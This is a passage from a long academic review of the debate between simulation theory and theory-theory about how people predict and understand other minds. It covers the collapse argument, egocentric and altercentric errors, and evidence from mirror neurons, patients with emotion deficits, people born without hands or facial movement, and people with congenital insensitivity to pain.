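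This gives simulation theory a definite scope, provided that "rational" has a definite meaning. Stich and Nichols think it does not. Heal allows rational people to break the strict rules of logic and probability, because everyone takes shortcuts and relies on whatever comes to mind. That leaves open how much irrationality is too much. People readily predict that a traveler who misses a flight by five minutes will be more upset than one who misses it by half an hour, though neither is worse off than the other. But they do not expect someone to keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was fake, though people often do. Heal calls this a striking case of irrationality. Stich and Nichols suspect that she judges whether a process is rational enough by whether people can predict it. If so, no wrong prediction could count against her view.

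Stich and Nichols propose that Heal should keep her restriction on what simulation covers but drop the appeal to rationality. On this version, some of the mechanisms that work on real beliefs and desires also accept pretend ones and others do not, and only research can show which. We cannot use this version to predict where people will go wrong. Stich and Nichols admit that theory-theory has the same weakness, since its defenders can always explain a mistake by saying that the person's theory was incomplete.

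### Does simulation collapse into theory?

Cognitive scientists usually explain an ability by supposing that people have stored knowledge relevant to it. Stich and Nichols (1992) argued in *Folk Psychology* that if the simulationists were right, this strategy would have failed in at least one important case. But some philosophers think simulation is only another way of having that knowledge.

Dennett argued for this in 1987 by asking what happens when a person pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what she will do when the wind blows. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

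1. What comes to mind when she pretends to be a bridge depends on her knowledge of physics and bridges.
2. Pretending to have another person's beliefs is no different.
3. So what comes to mind then depends on her knowledge of minds, which must be something like a theory.

The first premise is hard to deny. Someone who falsely believes that no bridge can hold more than its own weight, and who imagines a three-ton elephant on a two-ton bridge, will imagine the bridge collapsing.

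Heal and Goldman accept this and reject the second premise. To predict how a bridge will behave in the wind, a person has to rely entirely on what she knows, because nothing in her behaves like a bridge. But her own decision-making does behave like another person's. Robins, in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*, sets out two conditions that Goldman gave in 1989 for a simulation that needs no theory. The simulator's process must be the same as the other person's, or relevantly similar, and the two processes must start from the same or relevantly similar states. When both conditions hold, the processes will end in similar states, and neither person needs a description of how the process works.

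In 1999 the philosopher Frank Jackson argued that simulation still relies on theory. If simulation works because people are similar, he reasoned, a simulator must assume that the other person is like her, and she must derive this assumption from a general principle, such as that human beings are psychologically similar. Martin Davies and Tony Stone later formulated a version called the Me-You Principle. It says, roughly, that if my mental life would be a certain way in certain circumstances, yours would be too, other things being equal. This principle is a small piece of theory because it generalizes about minds.

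One reply is that simulation may work because people are alike, even if the simulator has no belief that they are, just as salt dissolves in water because of its molecular structure without knowing any chemistry. This seems right, since a person can treat others as like herself until something goes wrong without having reasoned her way to that policy. Robins reports that many simulationists are happy to grant the principle that people are alike anyway. The principle explains why it is reasonable to simulate someone, but the simulation still has to produce the prediction.

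A more serious threat comes from the idea of tacit knowledge. On an account that Davies developed from a suggestion by the philosopher Gareth Evans, a person tacitly knows a theory if she has a separate inner element for each of its propositions, and these elements cause her conclusions in a pattern that matches the theory's logic. The evidence for this would be that if she lost one element, she would lose every conclusion that depended on it and keep the rest.

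Heal shows how easily someone could meet this condition. Suppose a woman could briefly unhook her own heart, feed it pretend inputs and observe the results. When asked what happens to a man who has climbed three flights of stairs, she consults her heart and answers that his pulse will rise to 120. The size of her heart, its layout and the resilience of its muscle each affect a whole group of her answers, just as each proposition in a theory of hearts would. By the definition, she tacitly knows such a theory simply because she can consult her own heart. By the same definition, someone who consults her own mind tacitly knows a theory of minds.

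It would be an unusual sort of knowledge, because she couldn't forget part of it and it couldn't be false as long as other people's hearts were like hers. Heal thinks these features make it better than ordinary tacit knowledge and are no reason to deny that it is knowledge.

Davies tried to prevent the collapse by specifying more carefully what the simulator imagines. Steve's friend should imagine that the store has bananas, not that she believes the store has bananas. Her mechanism will then deal with stores and bananas and will not embody principles about beliefs. Heal replies that this covers only the middle of the process. The friend starts from the thought that Steve believes the store has bananas and finishes with the thought that he will go there. Whatever happens in between takes her from a thought about his mind to a thought about his behavior, as a tacit psychological theory would.

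Stich and Nichols suggested redefining the distinction between simulation and using a theory, so that a predictor counts as using a theory only if she stores the relevant information outside the system she uses to make her own decisions. Heal points out the strange result that a person who experimented on a spare mind would be using a theory, while a person who ran the same experiments on her only mind would be simulating. Heal doubts that anything very central to the philosophy of mind could depend on this difference.

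Heal's own solution is to stop treating the dispute as one about hidden mechanisms. She argues that the ability to think about other people's thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about whatever those thoughts concern. To work out what someone will conclude about babies, for example, one has to think about babies. Theory-theorists instead assume that knowing about babies is separate from knowing about people's thoughts about babies, much as it is separate from knowing about bank rates. Heal allows that people may also know general truths, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action, but these aren't enough to predict what a person with several particular beliefs and a particular desire will do. She adds that nobody has managed to write down a theory that can predict this, yet theory-theorists suppose that people acquire one in early childhood.

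Robins is not persuaded that any version of simulation avoids collapse into theory-theory. She argues that to explain mindreading, every version must at some point involve attributing mental states, which involves tacit psychological knowledge. In *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation*, Ravenscroft sees little risk of collapse when people simulate someone's reasoning about what is true. He thinks the risk is very great when they simulate reasoning about what to do, if such reasoning follows Hume's model, in which beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. He thinks there are compelling reasons to accept that model.

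If a tacit theory is any inner structure that reliably leads from facts about people to correct predictions, then Robins is right that simulators have one. But that definition is so loose that theory-theory would be true of almost anything that predicts people well. Robins's argument does not show whether Steve's friend predicts him with the same structure she uses to make her own decisions. Suppose an accident makes her much more cautious. If she predicts other people by simulation, she will tend to expect more caution from them too, unless she corrects for the change, whereas if she relies on separate knowledge about people, her predictions could stay the same.

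The collapse argument therefore does not refute the claim that people reuse their own mechanisms, even if it refutes the claim that they do so without any psychological knowledge. The difference between consulting one's own mind and consulting a spare one is central to whether a mind can predict others without using itself as the model, though Heal may be right that it matters little to the philosophy of mind in general.

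### Dividing the work

Most theorists now favor some hybrid account, but they disagree about which tasks belong to simulation and which to theory. In 2003, Nichols and Stich put tacit theory at the center and used simulation to supplement it. They had sketched one possible division of this kind in a 1997 paper. If Steve heard that the store had closed, his friend would simulate his reasoning to work out what else he would believe. She would then use a tacit theory, with its laws and list of exceptions, to predict what he would decide to do.

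Goldman's 2006 account instead gives simulation the main role and theory a smaller one. A simulator plausibly needs theory at the start, when she chooses which beliefs and desires to imagine. If she wrongly thinks that all devout Catholics share some belief, she may include that belief when simulating a Catholic friend and get the wrong answer, even though her own reasoning is sound. Goldman says that mindreading often involves simulation, but he does not specify how much of it is simulation.

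In Heal's 2003 account, people use simulation to follow another person's thinking when its steps make sense given the content of the thoughts, and theory to work out the effects of other causes, such as drugs. She regards following this kind of thinking as the core of mindreading, so hers too is mainly a simulation account.

Stich and Nichols describe another mixture. Suppose, in 1997, that Nichols wants to predict whom Stich would expect to become president if Bill Clinton died. He could use a theory about how people draw conclusions, but he would also need to know whether Stich believes that the vice president takes over and that Al Gore is vice president. Since they have never discussed it, the obvious solution is to assume that Stich shares his beliefs. Nichols would then be using the contents of his own mind as data without running any of its mechanisms off-line. Someone who predicts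 people entirely by theory may therefore still depend on her own beliefs for whatever she hasn't been told.

### How alike the two minds must be

Goldman's two conditions also show how simulation can fail. If the other person starts from different beliefs and desires, the simulator can often correct for this by imagining different inputs. But she has to know what the differences are, and she can't find that out by examining her own mind. For example, she has to learn that the acquaintance might vote for candidate B from what he says and does.

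Imagining different inputs may not help if the other person's mind works differently. For example, a sober person predicting what someone on a drug will do cannot make her own decision-making work as if she had taken the drug, whatever beliefs she imagines having. She might learn from experience that the drug makes people reckless and adjust her prediction, but she would then be relying on what she knows about the drug's effects rather than on the output of her simulation.

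Gallagher argues that people's motives, beliefs and desires are too varied for simulation to give anyone a reliable sense of what another person is thinking. Simulationists answer that people see and reason in very similar ways, so two people looking at the same scene will almost always have much the same experience. When people are less alike, simulationists expect them to mistakenly attribute their own states to each other, and count these egocentric errors as evidence for their theory. This answer is fair for perception and simple reasoning, but less reassuring for desires, which can differ in large and hard-to-see ways.

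Gordon suggests that simulation has served people well because early humans lived in small groups whose members shared the same surroundings and feared and wanted many of the same things. Children who see an adult frightened of something also learn to fear it, which makes them more like the adults around them and makes everyone easier to predict. A simulator may share little with a stranger from a distant culture beyond the basic conditions of human life. Gordon accepts that the simulator will then have to correct her projections extensively. The more of the stranger's responses she has to learn about separately, the less of the prediction comes from her own mind.

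## What mistakes about other people reveal

If a simulator forgets to correct for the differences between herself and a stranger, she will judge him to be more like her than he is. So mistakes can be better evidence than successes. Steve's friend can reach the same correct prediction by simulation or by theory, but if she gets him wrong, the direction of her mistake may show which one she used.

Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, explains the idea with an example from physics. An inner tube slides down a spiral waterslide that ends a foot above the pool. Many people draw its path from there to the water as a curve, as if the tube kept turning in the air. Almost nobody bends the path the other way, so the mistake comes from a wrong theory of motion rather than from guessing. Someone who slid a miniature tube down a scale model might also misjudge where it landed, but her errors would fall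 evenly around the right answer.

If people predict each other with a theory of mind, their errors should come from mistakes in that theory. If they use their own minds as the model, they should accurately predict people like themselves, even when nobody understands why people behave as they do. They should go wrong mainly when the other person is different or when they fail to set their own state aside, and their predictions should then be too close to what they themselves think, feel or would do.

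### Quirks that people share but do not expect

Stich and Nichols made the first argument of this kind in *Folk Psychology*. They call a way of predicting people "cognitively penetrable" if the predictor's knowledge or ignorance of psychology affects the result. In their airplane analogy, an engineer who relies on an incomplete theory will make mistakes where the theory has gaps, but one who tests a model doesn't need to know why it stalls. If people simulate, their ignorance of psychology should not make their predictions less accurate. To test this, Stich and Nichols looked for quirks that most people have but few know about.

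Their main example comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who in 1975 reported selling one-dollar tickets for a football pool in an insurance office. Some buyers chose their ticket and others had to take the one she offered. Shortly before the game, she asked what they would sell it back for. Those who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for the others. When Stich and Nichols described the study to undergraduates, the students predicted no significant difference. People are just as surprised to learn that shoppers who compare identical garments strongly prefer the ones on the right and deny, often with annoyance, that position influenced their choice.

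The students presumably had the same quirk as Langer's office workers. If they had run their own decision-making on the office workers' situation, the quirk should have appeared in their predictions.

Harris and Goldman replied that the students had used the wrong inputs, meaning pretend beliefs and desires unlike the office workers' real ones. Each office worker knew about only one way of getting a ticket and had owned the ticket for days. The students heard about both ways and had to answer within a minute or two. Stich and Nichols conceded that this criticism was fair.

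In *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and colleagues tried to remove the problem. They gave 30 people a ticket in a $30 lottery as a reward for judging whether 15 sentences were grammatical. Half chose from three tickets and half received one without a choice. About five minutes later, those who had chosen wanted an average of $6.29 to sell their ticket back, and the others wanted $1.60. The researchers then filmed someone going through each version, showed each film to a separate group of nearly 40 people, and asked them to predict how much he would want for his ticket.

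The observers predicted $7.82 on average if the seller had chosen his ticket and $9.37 if he had not. A few gave absurdly high figures, and without the predictions above $15, the averages were $4.62 and $3.47. Neither difference was statistically significant. The same observers correctly predicted 84% of his grammar judgments, and Nichols and his colleagues find it plausible that people predict such judgments by consulting their own sense of grammar. But they concluded that people do not predict decisions in this way. The observers came from the same population as the sellers and had watched the whole procedure, so neither their decision-making nor the information they put into it should have caused the error.

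This evidence has a weakness. Kühberger, Perner and colleagues (1995), in *Choice or No Choice*, failed in four experiments to find Langer's difference between people who chose and people who did not. Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, answered that their own sellers had shown the difference, and that whatever caused it was on film for the observers to see. They added that if simulation needs better conditions than these, it can't explain much of everyday prediction. This last point is a good one, but the argument depends on a difference found in only 30 people. If that difference was due to chance, the observers were right not to expect it. Without the extreme answers, the observers' predictions also differed in the right direction, though by $1.15 instead of $4.69. With groups of this size, the lack of a significant difference does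 not show that the observers expected none.

A better example comes from a study of the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more highly once one owns it. Loewenstein and Adler showed a class of students a mug with the school's logo and asked some of them to imagine owning one and predict how much cash they would trade it for. Then everyone received a mug and a real offer of cash. In one group, students predicted an average price of $3.73 but then asked for $5.40. Students who had made no prediction asked for $6.46. The students were predicting their own behavior, so no difference between two minds could explain the mistake. Nichols and colleagues also point out that it should be easy to pretend to own a mug one has just examined.

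Even so, the mistake is in the direction a simulationist would expect. The students did not yet own a mug, and their predictions were too close to the lower value that people put on things they don't own. Perhaps imagining that one owns a mug does not produce the attachment that comes from owning it. In that case the students did simulate, but the pretend input did not affect them as actual ownership would have.

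### What Stich and Nichols took back

In 1997 Stich and Nichols withdrew part of the argument, calling it a mistake to have claimed that simulation is not cognitively penetrable. Heal had agreed with them that ignorance of psychology cannot spoil a simulation that is properly set up and runs smoothly, but she pointed out that other beliefs can interfere. A simulator might correctly predict that a man will turn down a job, then discount the prediction because she thinks a friend who knows him well expects him to accept. Stich and Nichols added that if she is furious because she believes someone has erased her computer files, her anger may affect the decision she makes when simulating him.

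Heal, Stich and Nichols all attributed the errors about tickets and mugs to limits on what can be simulated, rather than to stray beliefs or moods. Heal thought simulation works only for rational processes, while Stich and Nichols thought it works only for mechanisms that accept pretend inputs. Allowing such limits was the larger concession, because it lets a simulationist explain a failure to predict a quirk as easily as a theory-theorist can. Stich and Nichols accepted that looking for such failures would no longer help to decide between the two accounts.

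According to Saxe, they went further in their 2003 book and said there was a strong initial presumption that people use simulation for the kinds of mindreading they do accurately and not for the kinds they do badly. Saxe disagrees, arguing that people adopt simplified theories because the simplifications usually work, so someone who relies on a theory will also be right most of the time. This seems correct, so accuracy alone is poor evidence for simulation.

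### Errors that lean away from oneself

Saxe relies on a different kind of mistake, in which people attribute to someone a mental state that neither he nor they have. She describes an experiment by Ted Ruffman in which a child and an adult sit in front of two dishes of beads. The round dish contains red and green beads, and the square one contains only yellow beads. Both see that a bead from the round dish goes into a bag, but only the child knows that it is green. The experimenter asks the child what color the adult thinks the bead is. The adult can't know, though he could reasonably think that it is either red or green. Most four-year-olds say that he thinks it is red.

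If the child had failed to set aside her own knowledge, she would have said green, and if she had succeeded, she would have said that he didn't know. She wasn't guessing either, since none of the children said yellow. Saxe concludes that young children follow the mistaken rule that people who don't know something get it wrong. The same rule would explain Fabricius's result with three boxes, where young children seemed to know only that Maxi would choose wrongly.

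In *Folk Psychology*, Stich and Nichols had used similar findings by Wimmer and his colleagues. In one experiment, two children sat on either side of a closed box, and one of them looked inside or heard from the experimenter what it contained. When the other child had looked or been told, most three-year-olds said that she did not know what was in the box, and children often said so even when they agreed that she had looked. They almost never made this mistake about themselves.

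Slightly older children made a subtler mistake. A child and another person both saw that a container held only chocolate nuts. The experimenter then moved one item into a bag out of the other person's sight, but told that person he had done so. Most four-year-olds said that the other person did not know what was in the bag, although they could work it out themselves under the same conditions. Stich and Nichols argue that the child had all she needed for a successful simulation, yet did not give the answer she would have reached in the other person's place. A theory-theorist can say that the child had learned that people know what they see, but not yet that they know what they can infer. This result is harder for simulation theory to explain than the lottery-ticket result, because here the child would have given the right answer by using her own mind.

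Adults make similar mistakes. The psychologists Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and how they thought their spouse would answer. People tended to claim as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but they expected their spouses to claim more of the good and less of the bad. Undergraduates who did not know the couples expected this bias to be even stronger. Kruger and Gilovich call the error "naive cynicism". A wife who used herself as the model would have expected her husband to be as even-handed as she was.

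In other situations people are too generous, expecting others to follow logic and the evidence more closely than they really do. Saxe argues that both errors match the common belief that people are generally reasonable but bend the truth in their own favor.

Simulationists can try to blame these errors on the inputs again. Saxe accepts this explanation for cases where people attribute too much of their own knowledge to others, because a simulator who forgets to remove what she knows will make that mistake. But Ruffman's children would have had to feed in the belief that the bead was red, which they knew to be false, and a simulationist has to explain why they chose that belief. The spouses would have had to feed in a self-serving attitude that did not appear in their own answers. If they got it from a general belief about how people talk about their marriages, that belief explains the error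 and they were using theory. Saxe does not object to a hybrid account in which theory supplies the inputs, but points out that it loses the simplicity that made simulation attractive.

### Simulating without the other person's biases

Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, try to explain the errors without any theory. They argue that people simulate each other's reasoning but usually leave out the biases that affect it, because the simulator is not in the situation that triggers those biases. The simulator may also be thinking slowly and carefully about a decision that the other person made quickly.

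Short and Riggs's clearest case is Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment. An experimenter told participants to give a learner increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. Of the 40 participants, 26 went on to the highest level. Milgram had given 14 Yale students a full description of the experiment and asked how many people out of 100 would go that far, and none said more than three. The students were calm and had time to reflect, while the participants had the experimenter standing over them and many were extremely tense. Short and Riggs suggest that the students simulated the decision without including the pressure to obey. Even observers who secretly watched the sessions were astonished, but they were not under that pressure either.

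Short and Riggs give the same explanation for why people do not expect others to keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was fake. In the study behind this example, a bogus test persuaded participants that they were good or bad at telling real suicide notes from fake ones. Participants still believed their results after learning that the test was bogus, and people who had watched them through a one-way mirror still believed those results too. Short and Riggs take this to show that observers develop the bias once their situation is similar enough to the participant's. That may be so, but the observers were keeping their own beliefs about the participant rather than predicting what she would believe, so the finding does not show that they would have simulated her correctly.

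Leaving a bias out of a simulation can explain why people fail to expect it, but it doesn't explain nearly as well why they expect a bias that isn't there, as the married couples did. Short and Riggs reply that Saxe oversimplifies this study. Spouses overstated their part in both good and bad events, probably because people remember their own actions more easily than other people's, and the predictors failed to simulate this effect of memory. But a predictor who left out this effect should have expected a fair answer from the spouse, not a self-serving one. Kruger and Gilovich also asked the undergraduates to explain their predictions, and 83% said, about at least one kind of event, that people would answer in ways that made themselves look good. Short and Riggs rightly warn that a process may fit a rule without using it, but these predictors stated the rule themselves, and it explains their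 mistake, which simulation does not.

Short and Riggs explain the bead experiment better, using a model that Riggs had developed with Donald Peterson. (In their description of it, the ignorant observer is a doll and the beads are sweets.) The child knows two relevant facts, that the bead came from the round dish and that it is green. To simulate the observer, she has to ignore the second fact, which leaves red and green as possibilities. But a young child who suppresses "green" as a fact also suppresses it as an answer, so she says "red". On this account she has no rule about ignorance, and she will stop making the mistake when she can better control what she suppresses.

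Saxe's rule and this explanation both predict the answer "red", so Ruffman's result doesn't show which is right. Researchers could test this by checking whether four-year-olds with better self-control make the mistake less often than others of the same age. The explanation works less well for the chocolate nuts, because the child and the other person both knew what had been in the container and that one item had gone into the bag. The child could therefore have worked out the other person's belief from facts she had no reason to ignore.

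### Errors that lean towards oneself

Many other mistakes do lean towards what the predictor would do or think. In a study by Lee Ross and colleagues in 1977, students decided whether they would walk around campus wearing a large sign that said "REPENT". Those who agreed thought that 60% of their fellow students would agree too, while those who refused thought that only 27% would. The two groups could not both be right, and Short and Riggs consider this very strong evidence for simulation because the students overestimated how similar other people were to them.

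People also tend to overestimate how much others know about something they know themselves, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. In 2007, Susan Birch and Paul Bloom reported this effect in adults, using a version of the false-belief task in which a girl puts her violin in one of several containers and someone moves it while she is away. Adults who knew which container the violin was now in were less confident that she would look in the original one than adults who knew only that it had moved, but only if the new container was a plausible place for her to look. Later replications found a smaller effect, so the result is not evidence that adults have nearly as much trouble with false beliefs as three-year-olds do.

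Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed in 2004 that people start from their own perspective and adjust it in steps until the answer seems plausible, so they usually stop too soon. Consistent with this, people made more egocentric errors when they were in a hurry and fewer when they were rewarded for accuracy. In 2010, Diana Tamir and Jason Mitchell scanned people's brains while they judged someone else's preferences. Activity in a region of the medial prefrontal cortex, which is also involved in thinking about oneself, increased with the difference between a person's judgment about the other and her own preference. Tamir and Mitchell took this as a sign that larger adjustments take more work, but the activity might instead come from noticing that the other person is different.

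All this makes it likely that people often start from themselves, but it doesn't show that they run their own mental processes off-line. Stich and Nichols (1995), in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, note that assuming someone shares one's beliefs only settles what he believes, and that people could then use either simulation or a theory to predict what he will do. Someone who uses a theory but fills gaps in her knowledge with her own beliefs, as in the example of Bill Clinton's successor, will therefore make egocentric errors too. So will someone who reasons that her own choice about the sign is some evidence of what other students would choose.

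Short and Riggs answer that simulation theory explains these errors more simply. A simulator starts with her own beliefs in place, while theory-theory needs a rule for attributing those beliefs to the other person and a way to leave out the ones that conflict with what that person thinks. This is a reason to prefer simulation theory, other things being equal, but it doesn't mean that theory-theory has failed a test.

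The three-year-old's mistake in the false-belief task is also less egocentric than it looks. Gordon had argued that simulation theory predicts the mistake and that theory-theory can hardly explain it. Stich and Nichols replied that the child does not want Maxi's chocolate herself but still expects him to go and get it, so she allows for his desire while ignoring his belief. Saxe adds that children understand at two that other people have different desires, but take at least another year to understand that they have different beliefs, even though the children have had beliefs and desires of their own all along. To explain this delay, each theory needs an assumption that does not follow from its basic account. Simulationists have to assume that pretend desires are easier to produce than pretend beliefs, and theory-theorists have to assume that children learn about desires first.

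Another person's perspective can also distort one's own judgment, an effect psychologists call altercentric bias. In 2010, Dana Samson and colleagues showed adults a picture of a room with dots on the walls and a human figure facing one side. The adults were slower to say how many dots they could see themselves when the figure could see fewer, even though they had no need to consider its view. This is a problem for anchoring and adjustment as a complete account of perspective-taking. If people could reach another perspective only by starting from their own and adjusting with effort, the figure's view should not have interfered so quickly. The effect doesn't favor theory over simulation, since either process might run automatically. It may not even involve mindreading, because arrows pointing at the dots can slow people down in a similar way.

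The errors that best distinguish the accounts are those people could have avoided by consulting their own minds, such as the four-year-olds' errors about the chocolate nuts and the spouses' errors about each other. These errors show that people rely on beliefs about how minds work even when using themselves as the model would have worked better, but they don't show that people never simulate. Stich and Nichols suggested that a better test would be to see whether people with impaired decision-making also predict other people badly, or predict them perfectly well while making bizarre decisions themselves.

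## Judging states one has never had or cannot produce

Researchers have run tests like the one Stich and Nichols proposed on abilities simpler than decision-making, by studying people born blind, without hands, without the use of their facial muscles, or without the ability to feel pain. If people recognize a state in others by reusing the mechanism that produces it in themselves, someone who lacks that mechanism should do badly. If people rely on knowledge instead, that person could have learned what they need from what others say and do.

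Simulation theory can allow for some success in judging unfamiliar experiences. Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe (2014) point out in *Thinking about seeing* that a simulator could piece together such an experience from similar ones of her own. But simulationists still expect her to have trouble. Gallese and Sinigaglia (2011) wrote that people who have no suitable states or processes to reuse will grasp other people's states only partly, or not at all.

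### Mirror neurons

In the early 1990s, Gallese and other researchers in Parma recorded single cells in the premotor cortex of macaque monkeys. This part of the brain helps plan whole actions, such as reaching for an object and grasping it. Some of the cells that fired when a monkey grasped something also fired when it watched a person do so, and researchers now call these cells mirror neurons. In 1998 Gallese and Goldman suggested that mirror neurons might play a part in mindreading.

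Human brains seem to have something similar. People find it much harder to make a hand movement while watching an incompatible one, which suggests that watching and acting compete for the same resources. In 2010 Roy Mukamel and colleagues reported recordings from 21 patients with electrodes in their brains because of epilepsy. Some cells responded both when a patient performed an action and when the patient watched someone else do it.

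It is less clear that mirror neurons represent anything about the other person's mind. In one experiment, a monkey watched someone pick up food either to eat it or to put it in a container, and some mirror neurons responded differently to the two actions before the movements looked any different. In another, the monkey saw a hand disappear behind a screen. Mirror neurons fired if the hand was reaching for an object but not if the person was miming, although the visible movement was the same.

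Saxe (2009) argues in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think* that in both cases the mirror neurons may have been predicting physical movements. She describes an experiment that could show whether they represent intentions. An actor sees an apple on a table, and then something blocks her view. Someone removes the apple while the monkey watches, and the actor reaches for it. The actor still intends to grasp the apple, but her hand is moving towards an empty table, as it would in a mime. Saxe predicts that the mirror neurons would not respond.

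In a later review, *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* (2022), Heyes and Caroline Catmur similarly conclude that brain areas with mirror neurons help people copy movements and distinguish types of grip, but do not help them work out what someone intends. They also report that researchers have looked for a fault in these areas that would explain autism and have not found one. On their account, mirror neurons come from ordinary learning, as when a child watches her own hand close around a cup and comes to associate the sight with the movement. So people do have mirror mechanisms for action, but these would not help Steve's friend work out that he has gone out for a banana.

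### Losing a feeling and failing to recognize it

A mirror mechanism for emotion would be more relevant, because recognizing that someone is disgusted is already a simple kind of mindreading. In 2003 Bruno Wicker and colleagues scanned 14 men while they inhaled disgusting smells and while they watched films of people sniffing a glass and looking disgusted. The smells and the films activated the same part of the anterior insula, a region deep in the folds of the cortex. But the men may have recognized the expression by sight, without using the insula, and then felt a little disgust as a result.

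Patients who have lost a feeling provide a better test. In 2000, Andrew Calder and colleagues described NK, a man with damage to the insula and neighboring structures. He felt less disgust than other people and had trouble recognizing it in faces. A woman, SM, shows a similar pattern for fear. Disease destroyed the amygdala, which helps people detect threats, on both sides of her brain.

Goldman and Chandra Sripada collected cases like these in 2005 and called them paired deficits. They added evidence about anger from volunteers who became worse at recognizing angry faces after taking a drug that blocks dopamine, a chemical involved in aggression. They argued that simulation theory predicts the pairing. If people recognized expressions by applying a theory, there would be no obvious reason for an injury that dulled someone's disgust to also remove her knowledge of what disgust looks like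 but leave the rest of the theory intact.

Huntington's disease can impair both a person's own disgust and their recognition of disgusted faces. In *Simulation Is Not Enough* (2013), the philosopher Luca Barlassina notes that people with the disease can still tell that someone is disgusted from other visual cues, such as the situation the person is in. He therefore favors a hybrid account of how people recognize disgust.

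Saxe makes a similar point about fear. People with amygdala damage can still recognize fear from someone's posture or social situation. They know what kinds of things frighten people, and they can make a frightened face when asked. Even SM's trouble recognizing fear in faces may come from where she looks. She tends not to look at people's eyes, which reveal a lot about fear. When researchers told her to look at them, her difficulty disappeared. An intact amygdala may therefore help people recognize fear by drawing their attention to the eyes rather than by reproducing the other person's fear.

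Saxe has no such explanation for NK, so disgust remains the better case for simulation. But the evidence comes from very few patients and concerns one way of recognizing one emotion.

### People born without hands or facial movement

Brain damage often affects several abilities at once, so it is hard to tell which loss caused which. Studying people born without a limb avoids much of this problem. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) compared eight people born with missing or severely shortened arms to 27 people with typical limbs.

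In the first task, participants watched an actress mime 20 actions, such as playing the guitar. They saw each action in a series of 14 clips, starting with one that lasted a third of a second and continuing with longer ones, and tried to name the action after each clip. The people without typical arms needed a median of 4.3 clips and the others needed 4.7, so never having made these movements did not put the first group at a disadvantage.

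The second, harder task showed an actor only as 12 moving points of light, most of them on his joints. The controls recognized a median of 14 out of 20 arm and hand actions, whereas seven of the eight people without typical arms recognized a median of 10. On 20 other actions, such as walking backward, the medians were 17 and 18, respectively. The eighth person, who also had no legs, did worse than the controls on both kinds of action. Almost everyone could name the arm and hand actions when an actor mimed them in an ordinary film, so the actions were familiar.

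This result made Vannuscorps and Caramazza change their minds. From an earlier study of five of the same people, they had concluded that vision was enough to recognize actions even from points of light. They now think that people usually recognize an action by matching what they see to a stored description of it, and that covert imitation helps when the match fails. Imitation may keep the movement in memory while the observer tries to identify it, much as people repeat a phone number to themselves to remember it.

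The eight people differed in how much they could imitate. Three had no arms or hands, but one had normal hands just below her shoulders and could presumably copy many finger movements. This slightly weakens the first result as evidence against simulation. It also makes the second result more striking, because the group did worse with points of light even though some members could copy part of what they saw.

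Supposed signs of simulation can also be misleading. When people judge whether a drawing shows a left or a right hand, they take longer if it would be awkward to put their own hand in that position. Psychologists usually take this delay as a sign that people imagine moving their own hand. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* describes a man who was born without upper limbs and had never felt a phantom hand. He was as fast and accurate as other people and slowed down for the same awkward positions.

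There is a similar argument about facial expressions. According to *Children with facial paralysis due to Moebius syndrome exhibit reduced autonomic modulation*, people recognize expressions less well when experimenters interfere with the movement of their own facial muscles. This suggests that people normally copy an expression and use the copy to recognize it. But copying may influence recognition without being necessary for it, just as watching a speaker's lips affects what people hear even though they can understand speech on the phone.

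Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020), in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, tested whether people need to copy expressions to recognize them. They compared 11 people with Moebius syndrome, a rare condition that paralyzes the face from birth, with 25 young adult controls. The five tasks were difficult and included some that simulationists had said require simulation, such as telling genuine smiles from fake ones. Two of the 11, who could make only very small facial movements, performed normally on all five. They also mixed up the same expressions as the controls did, so they were probably not relying on some unusual strategy.

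The other nine did not reach that level on every task, which a simulationist could count as evidence for simulation theory. But the syndrome often affects eye movement, vision and thinking as well, and these impairments could also explain the difficulties. Vannuscorps and colleagues mention an earlier study in which five of six people with the syndrome had trouble recognizing expressions. All five also had trouble identifying faces or with more basic visual tasks. The two successful participants therefore tell us more than the other nine, because no other impairment can explain a success.

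However, someone who has never been able to move her face may have compensated by developing a different way of recognizing expressions, in which case her success is little evidence of how other people do it. Sessa, Schiano Lomoriello and colleagues (2022), in *Degenerate pathway for processing smile and other emotional expressions*, looked for such compensation by recording the brain activity of seven people with Moebius syndrome and seven without. Participants saw a face that blended two expressions, such as sadness and anger, and then judged whether a second face was the same. The brain activity of participants without the syndrome fitted a pathway that includes premotor areas, while the activity of those with it fitted a pathway lower in the brain, which the researchers consider an alternative route.

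Vannuscorps and Caramazza reply that people who lose motor abilities as adults can also recognize actions well. They describe a patient, J.R., whose ability to perform actions declined over three years as the parts of the brain that control movement wasted away. J.R. continued to recognize actions as quickly and accurately as other people. *Embodying functionally relevant action sounds in patients with spinal cord injury* reports that people with paralyzed legs recognize the sounds of leg actions normally. This result is weaker evidence because these patients had walked before their injury and their brains may still have been able to simulate walking.

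If Sessa and colleagues are right, most people use their motor system when they look at faces, but their experiment doesn't weaken the finding that someone can read faces well without it. The compensation argument therefore defends simulation theory only as a description of typical people. It implies that simulation isn't necessary for every mind, since a person who compensates reads faces in another way.

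### Knowing that something hurts and knowing how much

People with congenital insensitivity to pain can burn or cut themselves without feeling pain. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues asked such patients to judge other people's pain in three tasks. The patients' ratings of painful situations described in words did not differ from those of a control group. They were also about as likely as the controls to infer pain from a facial expression. In the third task, they watched films of painful events but could not see or hear how the victim reacted. Their pain ratings were significantly lower and more varied than the controls', and they felt less distress.

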